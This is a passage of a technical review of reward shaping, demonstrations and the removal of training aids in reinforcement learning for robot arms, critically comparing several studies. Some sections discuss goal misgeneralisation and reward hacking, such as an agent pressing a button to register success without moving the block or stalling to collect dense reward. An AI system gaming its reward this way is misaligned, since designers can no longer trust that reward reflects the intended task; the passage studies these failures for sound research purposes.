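*Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning* (2020) shows how easily extra terms enter a sparse reward. The agent had to lift a single molecule off a surface with a fine tip. The paper argues that sparse rewards do not induce unwanted behaviour as shaped ones can, but its reward includes more than the 1 for success. It also gives −1 for breaking the bond between tip and molecule and 0.01 for every step before the end. Breaking the bond also makes the lift fail, so the penalty adds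 no separate requirement. In a task where the agent moves a block to a target, however, the block can arrive cracked, so a penalty for damage would add a requirement.

### Guidance as information about manner

Vasan and colleagues acknowledge that guiding rewards reflect the designer's preferred behaviour and treat this as a source of bias. The opposing view is that this is a reason to use them. If the designer wants the block handled gently but the success test doesn't measure force, a force penalty or a recording of a careful person supplies the missing information.

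In the earlier pushing example, when every push earned the same task reward, an imitation penalty made the arm copy the demonstrator's push exactly. This is a flaw if the demonstrator chose that push arbitrarily. But if the demonstrator pushed lightly to avoid cracking the block, the light force may be the most useful information in the recording.

Potential-based shaping cannot supply this kind of information. If the task reward ranks a rough, quick arm above a gentle, slow one, no potential will reverse that ranking. A lasting force penalty has to change the ranking to make the arm gentler. It also forms a hackable pair with the success test, because an arm that never touches the block gets the lowest penalty but fails the test.

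The designer should therefore count the force penalty as part of the task reward and choose its size carefully. In the example above, the penalty must lower the slamming arm's return by at least 3.9 more than the gentle arm's, or slamming remains better. It must lower the gentle arm's return by less than 18.7, or leaving the block alone, with a return of −31.8, becomes the best choice.

### Which features of a demonstration are intended

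The main objection to learning manner from demonstrations is that the learner cannot tell which features the demonstrator intended. Suppose a person lifts a block 15 cm, moves it slowly, pauses halfway and approaches the target from the left. The lift clears a cup and the slow pace protects the block, but the pause comes from a flicker in the person's headset and the approach is habit. To the learner, each of the four features could be intended or accidental, so the recording has 16 possible readings.

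Behaviour cloning copies all four. The Q-filter and annealing do not solve the problem, because they let the agent drop demonstrated behaviour according to its effect on the training reward. If that reward measures only success and time, the slow pace is among the first behaviours the agent drops, along with the pause. A designer who wants to keep the slow pace but remove the pause has to specify this some other way.

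Varied recordings help the learner infer the purpose of an action. If the person lifts the block high only when a cup is in the way, the learner has evidence that the lift is for avoiding the cup. More recordings that all include the cup would not provide this evidence.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the demonstrator's reward from recorded behaviour, so that an agent can pursue the same aim instead of copying movements. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much about the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited demonstrations. If two rewards lead the demonstrator to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

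The answer depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. One common model assumes a person who makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. In state s, this person takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, a′)

Here A is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, and a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. Potential-based shaping changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so A doesn't change. In cell 2 of the corridor, where going right is better than going left by 0.171, a demonstrator with β = 10 goes right 85% of the time with or without shaping. An observer therefore can't tell from the demonstrations whether the demonstrator's reward included shaping.

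Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model, only one other kind of change to the reward leaves behaviour the same. It shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a hard push lands a block on its target half the time and on the floor otherwise, and the episode ends either way. A reward of 1 only for landing on the target and a reward of 1 only for landing on the floor both average 0.5, so they lead to the same behaviour.

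A perfect demonstrator reveals even less about the reward, because the recordings show only which actions are best, not how much worse the others are. A reward fits the recordings if each state can be assigned a number Ψ(s) such that every best action earns Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) and every other action earns less than that formula gives for it. The best actions stay the best whichever numbers are chosen. In states the demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, provided it does not make leaving the demonstrated route better than following it.

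Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the environment stays the same, the best policy for any reward that fits unlimited demonstrations is also best under the true reward, at least in the states the demonstrator visits. Rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same best policies even in a new environment, because the invariance theorem holds for every task.

Shifting reward between an action's possible results is more dangerous. Suppose the agent moves to a rougher table, where the hard push lands on the target 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for landing on the target now averages 0.9 for that push, and a reward of 1 for landing on the floor averages 0.1. If a cautious push averages 0.4 under both rewards, an agent trained on the first pushes hard and one trained on the second pushes cautiously. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have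 different probabilities in the new environment, its average reward there could be anything. They conclude that demonstrations are too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, for example from a simulator to a real robot.

This is a worst case. It requires a reward that depends on what an action leads to, as a success test does, and an algorithm biased towards simple rewards might still select the sensible one. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining sources reduces the ambiguity if each source rules out rewards that the other allows. Watching the demonstrator on both tables, for instance, would distinguish the two rewards. But their results assume unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves exactly as modelled, which people rarely do. Skalse and colleagues warn that a kind of data may look less ambiguous only because the analysis makes less realistic assumptions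 about it.

Most methods covered so far do not infer a reward from demonstrations. But if unlimited demonstrations are not enough to identify the demonstrator's aim, neither are 20 or 100.

### Two rewards that differ only at a new goal

A goal-conditioned agent also has to handle goals that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a low wall divides a table, and a person demonstrates lifting a block over it to targets on the other side, all of them on the table's surface. Reward A is 0 if the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. Reward B is the same, except that it measures distance from the point on the table directly below the target. For a target on the table, that point is the target itself, so A and B are identical in every state.

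| Target | Block's position | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | At the target | 0 | 0 |
| On the table | 10 cm to one side | −1 | −1 |
| 20 cm above the table | Held at the target | 0 | −1 |
| 20 cm above the table | On the table below the target | −1 | 0 |

Unlimited demonstrations with targets on the table cannot separate these rewards, but a single demonstration with a raised target would.

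### A wrong reward and a wrongly generalised goal

Suppose the designer writes reward A, trains the arm only with targets on the table, and then sets a target in the air. The arm lifts the block over the wall and puts it down below the target. The reward was right, but the policy learned a different behavior that earned the same reward in training. If the designer had written reward B by mistake, the arm might behave the same way, but then the reward would be wrong.

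The difference between A and B shows up when the arm practises with raised targets. Under A, putting the block down below the target earns −1, so practice can correct the mistake, but under B it earns 0, so practice strengthens it. Steven Byrnes draws the same distinction in *Reward Function Design*, a post on how rewards might shape the motives of future AI systems. He separates a wrong reward, which favours behaviour the programmer did not want, from a wrongly generalised goal, which arises because the learned value function departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. In a goal-conditioned agent, the critic's estimates for goals it never practised are extrapolations, and they can be wrong even when the reward is right.

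Researchers call the wrongly generalised case *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations, showing that an agent trained on a reward may pursue a proxy for that reward instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as a case where the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. The definition does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal, so it can apply to a simple robot policy. The wall in the example matters because it ensures that the arm has learned to lift. An arm that had only pushed blocks would fail on raised targets through lack of skill.

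To tell the two failures apart, a designer can score the agent on the suspected proxy as well as the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with proxy goals that it never used in training. An agent that scores well on the proxy but badly on the intended goal is competently pursuing the wrong goal, while one that scores badly on both probably lacks skill.

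The distinction affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states that goal misgeneralisation requires either a training environment that is too narrow or a proxy that coincides with the goal during training and separates from it later. Both conditions hold if every target lies on the table. Hindsight relabelling could help in this example because the block passes through the air on its way over the wall, so some substitute goals would be above the table.

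It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will adopt. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then followed colour instead of shape. It traced this to the arbitrary colour channel the agents had learned to use to detect the object. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in similar mazes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour.

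### Reward as the agent's goal or as the source of its habits

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about what a reward does to an agent. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, which makes reward look like the agent's goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that this picture is usually wrong and that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A robot arm rewarded for delivering blocks becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to the reward, but the reward itself need not be its goal.

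The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This view is strongest for agents that choose actions by searching for plans with high predicted reward, but most policies covered here do not search.

In a later defence, TurnTrout says the essay was about agents that value the reward signal itself, and that agents finding unintended ways to earn reward do not count against it. He proposes testing whether an agent reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, as a reward optimiser would. For the arm, this could mean pressing a button that makes the program record a success, instead of moving the block.

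He has withdrawn one argument, that agents cannot come to seek reward because they know nothing about it early in training. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. The argument still seems reasonable for robot policies trained from scratch, which have no such prior knowledge.

These views have different implications for an aid the designer plans to remove. Suppose an arm gets a bonus for lifting the block, and the designer anneals the bonus to zero. Carrying the block takes 20 steps, for a return of −16.6 under the success test, and sliding it takes 18, for a return of −15.2.

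If reward is the agent's goal, removing the bonus leaves the success test as the goal, and with enough training the arm should switch to sliding. The designer then mainly needs to get the final reward right. If reward instead forms habits, removing the bonus does not undo the lifting habit. The arm has to try sliding and earn more reward for it than for lifting. If both routes took 20 steps, they would earn the same remaining reward, and training would not push the arm to switch.

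In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes learning as gradually sculpting an agent's motives into a closer approximation of the reward. Too much sculpting leads the agent to exploit errors in the reward, while stopping early leaves its motives dependent on the path training took. He is writing about hypothetical human-like AI, but a designer deciding when to remove a shaping reward faces a similar choice.

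Slides by de Font Reaulx present another view, in which reward signals are observations that give the agent evidence about a hidden target. Such an agent could treat a shaping reward as a fallible hint and rely on it less as it gathered evidence about success. Standard learners cannot do this, because the critic fits the total reward as if every number were exact.

Brown and Young provide the most relevant evidence on whether early rewards leave lasting habits. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, with a reward of 1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. After 3 million steps, they trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second object, giving 108 agents in all. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never been trained to reach, and recorded which it reached first.

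The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. Features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them. If the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

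These results favour the habit view, since the second reward alone does not account for the agents' preferences. They do not refute the view that training moves agents towards the current reward, because the second stage gave no feedback on most of the choices that Brown and Young tested. Their first stage also trained agents on a different goal, not with a shaping reward or demonstrations that were phased out. But the experiment is a reason to test an agent on unfamiliar goals after removing an aid, because a habit from early training may not show on goals the agent has practised.

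## Removing the aids, and comparing the final behaviour with and without them

Designers of goal-reaching agents often add a shaping reward or a cloning loss while the agent is weak, then remove it so that training ends on the task reward alone. From then on, any policy that is optimal for the training reward is also optimal for the task, even if the aid was badly chosen. But the agent may not find such a policy, because habits from early training can persist after the reward that formed them is gone, as in Brown and Young's mazes.

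### Lowering the weight on a schedule

The simplest method is the falling weight that Ding and colleagues gave their cloning loss, which works for a shaping reward too.

In the checkpoint example, reaching the goal earns 10, while circling for 20 steps at a bonus of 0.6 per step earns 12. Once the designer lowers the bonus below 0.5, an agent that can reliably reach the goal earns more by going there.

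But an agent that has circled for a long time may have become worse at reaching the goal. If it now succeeds in only 30% of attempts, trying earns 3 on average, so the bonus has to fall below 0.15 before trying earns more than circling. If it never succeeds, trying earns nothing, and when the bonus reaches zero the agent faces the original sparse-reward problem. It may be in a worse position than an untrained agent, because many programs also reduce random exploration as training goes on. Lowering the bonus early avoids this, but the agent may then lose the guidance before it has learned to reach the goal.

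### Switching from a dense reward to a sparse one

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, removed the dense reward all at once. Their method, Dense2Sparse, trains on a dense reward for a preset number of episodes, then on a sparse one. They worried more about measurement errors than about loopholes in the reward.

In the first task, a simulated arm had to touch a 5 cm block. A neural network estimated the block's position from one camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The dense reward at each step was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the estimated distance to the block in metres. This gives about 0.04 at 20 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.54 at 5 cm. When d was 3 cm or less, the reward was 1. The sparse reward was 1 for touching the block and 0 otherwise, and did not depend on the camera.

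Luo and colleagues then turned the camera by 5° or 10° without retraining the network, which made its estimates much worse. The table shows the approximate reward per episode, out of 200, calculated from the block's true position. Success rates are in brackets where the paper's text gives them.

| Camera shift | Sparse reward only | Dense reward only | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 (95%) | 165 (100%) | 175 (100%) |
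| 5° | 80 (50%) | 155 | 175 (100%) |
| 10° | 55 (33%) | 105 | 175 (100%) |

A badly aimed camera shifts the point where the dense reward is highest. If the estimate of the block's position is 10 cm off, an arm that follows the dense reward perfectly hovers beside the block. After the switch to the sparse reward, hovering earns nothing, but the arm is close enough to touch the block through small random movements. Sparse-only agents received the same faulty estimates as input, so those estimates cannot have made the task impossible. More likely, these agents touched the block too rarely in training to learn from it.

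Whether the switch to sparse rewards works depends on what the agent learned in the dense phase. An arm that had learned not to touch the object, as happened with the failed distance rewards, would enter the sparse phase with no successes to learn from. In an off-policy learner, old transitions also keep their dense rewards after the switch unless the program recomputes them.

In a second task the arm had to lift the block. Agents trained on one reward throughout succeeded 60% of the time with the sparse reward and 65% with the dense one, while agents that switched from dense to sparse succeeded 99% of the time. But the "sparse" reward gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, so the switch removed only the distance term and kept a staged shaping reward. Under that reward, an arm holding the block should try to lift it only if the risk of losing it permanently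 is below 44%. Luo and colleagues trained each method three times, in simulation.

### Biasing the choice of actions

Behboudian and colleagues keep the aid out of the reward altogether. Their alternative to the failed conversion of advice into potentials is called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward. Separately, it learns H(s, a), the discounted total of advice that follows each action, where the advice can be any reward at all. It then chooses the action with the highest

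Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0.

In cell 2 of the corridor, going right is better by 0.171. Suppose the agent's Q-values are already accurate, but bad advice makes H higher by 1 for going left. The agent goes left as long as ξ is above 0.171. This lasts for the first 5 episodes if C is 5 and the first 42 if C is 50. After that, the advice has no effect on its choices. If the advice had been part of the reward instead, it would have changed the Q-values, and the agent would have had to unlearn it.

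Once ξ reaches 0, the agent learns from the task reward alone, so the usual convergence results apply if it keeps trying every action. But the advice has already influenced what the agent has experienced. In a small grid, later exploration can make up for that. A network controlling a robot arm may have practised only the movements the advice favoured, and it may keep improving those.

When advised to move away from the goal, the PIES agent still found the shortest path in a two-by-two grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided agent in a 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing. These results are averages over 30 to 50 runs, more than most robot experiments have.

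The way Behboudian and colleagues chose C weakens the result, though. They tried several values and reported the best for each kind of advice, which in the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer could only choose C this way by knowing whether the advice was good, and would then not need the method's protection.

### Learning how much of an aid to keep

A fixed schedule takes no account of whether the aid is helping. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, adjust the weights according to their effect on the task return. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

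φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × added reward

An inner loop trains the agent under the current weights until its policy converges. An outer loop estimates how a small change in the weights would alter that policy, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the task return. The outer loop also favours weights under which the agent can learn with a small discount factor, because the rewards they produce quickly show which actions are good.

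With φ₁ and φ₃ at 0 and φ₂ at 1, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the best weights do at least as well as no aid, apart from the effect of the preference for a small discount. But the program adjusts the weights in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, and the method assumes that the inner learner converges. Training also begins with a warm-up on the plain sum of the two rewards. If the agent never succeeds during the warm-up, no small change in the weights will appear to raise a sparse task return, and the outer loop will have no signal for adjusting them.

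Gupta and colleagues tested the method with good and bad added rewards. The best possible score is 500 for balancing a pole and close to 1 for driving an underpowered car up a hill.

| Task and added reward | Plain sum | Added reward used as a potential | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, reward for good actions | 499 | 9 | 487 |
| Pole, reward for bad actions | 9 | 500 | 476 |
| Car, reward for good actions | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
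| Car, reward for speed | 0.63 | 0 | 0.90 |

The learned weights did little harm when the added reward was good and prevented most of the damage when it was bad. The results in the potential column are strange because, in three of the four rows, the added reward depended on the action and the agent did not add the potential back before choosing, as it must with potentials of that kind. With a bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.99, two recommended actions in a row earn 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while a discouraged action followed by a recommended one earns 0.99. So the agent avoided the recommended actions, which ruined good advice and made bad advice useful. These three rows are weak evidence about potentials that depend only on the state.

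In a gridworld with a misleading bonus for entering the centre cell, the learned weight turned the bonus into a penalty. For a simulated running robot, the task reward was the distance covered, and the added reward was a penalty for joint effort. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times larger, only the agents with learned weights made progress. But the designer may have included the effort penalty to influence how the robot runs, and tuning the weights by distance alone will discard that preference whenever it reduces the distance covered.

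### Denser rewards and annealing on long tasks

In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much shaping a cloned policy needs when it then practises ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

A separate network estimated which subtask the robot was on and how far it had progressed. From these estimates they built a reward for each completed subtask and a denser reward for progress at each step. They tested these rewards with two learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and their own variant, SAPO. PPO, a standard method, improves a policy using its own recent attempts. If the robot puts away one object and then drops the next, PPO also tends to lower its estimate of the correct actions before the drop. SAPO lets only part of that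 reduction pass back into a completed subtask. The table shows success rates.

| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Success and subtasks | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Success and progress at each step | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Success and progress at each step, annealed | – | 89.6% |

Denser rewards did better under PPO, but under SAPO the subtask reward did better than the step reward, and annealing the step reward did best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dense rewards guide a weak policy well but later dilute the success signal and draw the policy towards local gains.

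The data can hardly support that explanation. Each figure comes from 500 test attempts, so the last three SAPO results correspond to 447, 445 and 448 successes. A gap of 0.6 percentage points would need more than 20,000 attempts per variant to reach twice its standard error, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each variant. Switching from PPO to SAPO under the success-only reward made a much larger difference, adding 48 successes. A more cautious reading is that the density of the reward mattered little once the algorithm stopped penalising completed subtasks.

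The step reward is also potential-based, with the estimated share of the task completed as its potential, so in theory it needs no annealing. Gupta and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping doesn't change the average update for the simplest policy-gradient learners, which use the full return after each action, but can make updates noisier. PPO relies partly on a learned critic, so the reward can still help it.

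But the program sets the shaping reward to zero on the last transition of an episode. As Grześ pointed out, this does not cancel the potential, and the robot keeps credit for partial progress when time runs out. Take the arm holding a plug at a progress of 0.9, with one move left that fails with probability q and then reduces progress to 0 for good. Let the shaping weight be α and ignore discounting. Holding still until the time limit earns 0.9α, while trying earns (1 − q)(1 + 0.9α). Trying pays only if

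q < 1/(1 + 0.9α)

This limit is 53% at a weight of 1 and 92% at a weight of 0.1, and it disappears at a weight of zero. Annealing therefore fixes a flaw in this reward, though setting the potential of the final state to zero would have fixed it from the start. The schedule lowers α linearly over a chosen interval. The designer can also keep a fixed fraction of α, in which case part of the flaw remains.

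### A dense reward that stays

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) never remove the dense reward term. They trained a vision-language model on about 27,000 episodes to score progress from 0 to 1. The episodes included simulated collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, because most earlier training data showed only successes.

In simulation, they added this score to the success reward and fine-tuned a robot policy with PPO on LIBERO. They describe the success rates as competitive with or better than those from the success reward alone. On a real arm, the policy stacked cups in 8 of 10 attempts instead of 6, and put a ball in a basket in 7 of 10 instead of 4. The combined gain of five successes in 20 attempts could be due to chance.

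The result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose permanent step reward also beat the success reward under PPO. *DenseReward* compares a permanent dense term only with none, so it remains unclear whether annealing would have done better still.

The reward in *DenseReward* is given for being in a high-scoring state, so it is not potential-based. In simulation, the paper weights the dense rewards so that they add up to at most 1 over a full episode, the same as the reward for success. In an episode of 100 decisions, each dense reward is therefore at most 0.01. A robot that holds a ball above the basket at a score of 0.9 earns 0.009 for every decision it waits. If success ends the episode and the discount factor per decision is above 0.991, the robot earns more by waiting and dropping the ball at the last moment than by dropping it at once. It could do this in every attempt and keep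 a success rate of 100%, so only its completion times would show the problem.

On the real arm, the reward for each decision is the progress score minus 1, except for a successful last decision, whose reward is the score itself. If the last move is certain to succeed, the arm gains nothing by waiting. But if 20 decisions remain and a failed last move would reduce the score to 0 for good, the move is worth attempting only if the risk of failure is below about 14%. Without the progress score in the reward, it would always be worth attempting.

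Fang and colleagues saw no sign of this in their success rates. However, their real-robot training lasted only about 20 attempts for the cups and 10 for the ball, which may have protected these policies in the same way as early stopping.

### Comparing how a hand moves

Most of these experiments compare policies only by success rate. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured more than that in *Real-time Dexterous Telemanipulation with an End-Effect-Oriented Learning-based Approach*. They trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a block on its palm to a given angle, using hindsight relabelling and five runs per reward. The sparse reward was 0 at the goal angle and −1 otherwise. The dense reward added a penalty proportional to the remaining angle.

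They then moved the target smoothly back and forth at two speeds and two widths, and recorded how the hand followed it. The table gives the average over these four combinations.

| Measure | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared tracking error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Delay behind the target | 0.09 s | 0.04 s |
| Movements at maximum strength | 11% | 17% |
| Total commanded joint movement | 633 | 306 |

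Agents trained with dense rewards followed the target with about twice the delay of those trained with sparse rewards, and commanded about twice as much joint movement, which Wang and colleagues call energy consumption. The sparse-reward agents were more likely to use full strength when they moved. A success rate would not have revealed these differences.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that dense training tracks smooth targets more accurately and that sparse training copes better with sudden changes. Both claims rest on the best test of each agent. In those tests, the error on the smooth target was 0.004 for dense and 0.009 for sparse, and the error on a sudden change of 1 radian was 0.047 for dense and 0.020 for sparse. However, on average, the dense agents had a lower error on two of the four smooth targets, the same error on one, and a higher error on the fastest and widest. After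 the sudden change, the dense agents on average settled slightly sooner, in 102 steps against 109, and ended closer to the target.

When a person supplied the target angle by turning a real block, the hand dropped its own block in 1 of 10 tests after dense training and in 5 of 10 after sparse training. The dense agents look clearly better here, though ten tests each is a small sample.

Wang and colleagues also used different success tolerances, 0.05 radians (about 3°) for the dense agents and 0.1 radians (about 6°) for the sparse ones. This affects every measure in the comparison. The final success rates of about 70% and 80% therefore measure different things. An agent trained with the looser tolerance earns no extra reward for getting closer than 6°, so the tighter tolerance alone could explain the extra joint movement and the steadier handling. Training agents on all four combinations of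 reward and tolerance would separate their effects.

### Learning without a shaping reward or demonstrations

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained an agent without demonstrations, reward shaping or a success test. The agent receives only one description of the finished state, such as a block in the left-hand bin. The four tasks were moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg into a hole, and steering a point through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze.

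The method works as follows:

1. In every episode, the agent tries to reach the one difficult goal.
2. The program samples a state and an action from the replay buffer, together with a state that came later in the same episode. It mixes this later state with later states that belong to other samples.
3. The critic learns to give the true later state a higher score than the others. It thereby learns which states tend to follow which actions, and failed episodes teach it as much as successful ones.
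4. The policy learns to choose actions for which the critic gives the goal a high score. It practises this on many goals, although the agent pursues only one when it acts.

Liu and colleagues expected this to fail. Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic's scores for it are guesses, and nothing in the method deliberately drives exploration. Yet the agents learned to move the hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. They first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid and 15,895 with the peg. Over five runs per task, they succeeded considerably more often than agents that practised on a range of easy to hard goals chosen by a person. Liu and colleagues also report that the method beat one that generates its own subgoals and one that trains on dense rewards. They have no theoretical explanation for why the method works so well.

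The agents still received some guidance. Someone has to supply the finished state, and the policy practises on many goals, which resembles hindsight relabelling. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the single goal, performance fell. The tests covered only that goal, so they do not show that the agent could place a block wherever a user asked. An attempt counted as a success if the agent came close to the goal at any step, which is easier than staying there.

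These agents also show how much behaviour can vary without any aid. In one task, among runs that differed only in their random seed, one learned to push and flick the block, another learned to pick it up gently, and others chose a method according to where the block started. A difference in how one aided and one unaided agent do a task may therefore have nothing to do with the aid, and a comparison needs several runs of each to show that the aid is responsible.

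### What each comparison controlled

The studies differ in how well they can show an effect on the final behaviour.

| Study | Size of the comparison | Setting | Same success test for all agents | Measured besides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, switch to sparse reward | 3 runs | Simulated arm | Yes | Closeness to the block |
| Behboudian and colleagues, decaying advice | 30 to 50 runs | Grids, pole balancing | Yes | Steps per episode |
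| Gupta and colleagues, learned weights | 15 runs on the running robot | Simulated control | Yes | Learned weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, annealed progress reward | 500 tests per variant | Simulated arm | Yes | Nothing about manner |
| Fang and colleagues, permanent progress reward | 500 tests in simulation, 10 per real task | Simulated and real arms | Yes | Nothing about manner |
| Wang and colleagues, dense against sparse | 5 runs | Simulated hand | No | Delay, joint movement, drops |
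| Liu and colleagues, no reward or demonstrations | 5 runs | Simulated arm, maze | Yes | Positions visited, strategies |

The study with the most detailed measurements of movement used different success tests for different agents. The only real-robot comparison of agents trained with and without a shaping reward has ten attempts per task. None of the seven studies withdrew an aid and then tested whether the agent still moved differently from agents that had never had it. Such a test would need several runs of each kind of agent, the same success test for both, and records of force, path and completion time, including on goals the agents had never practised.
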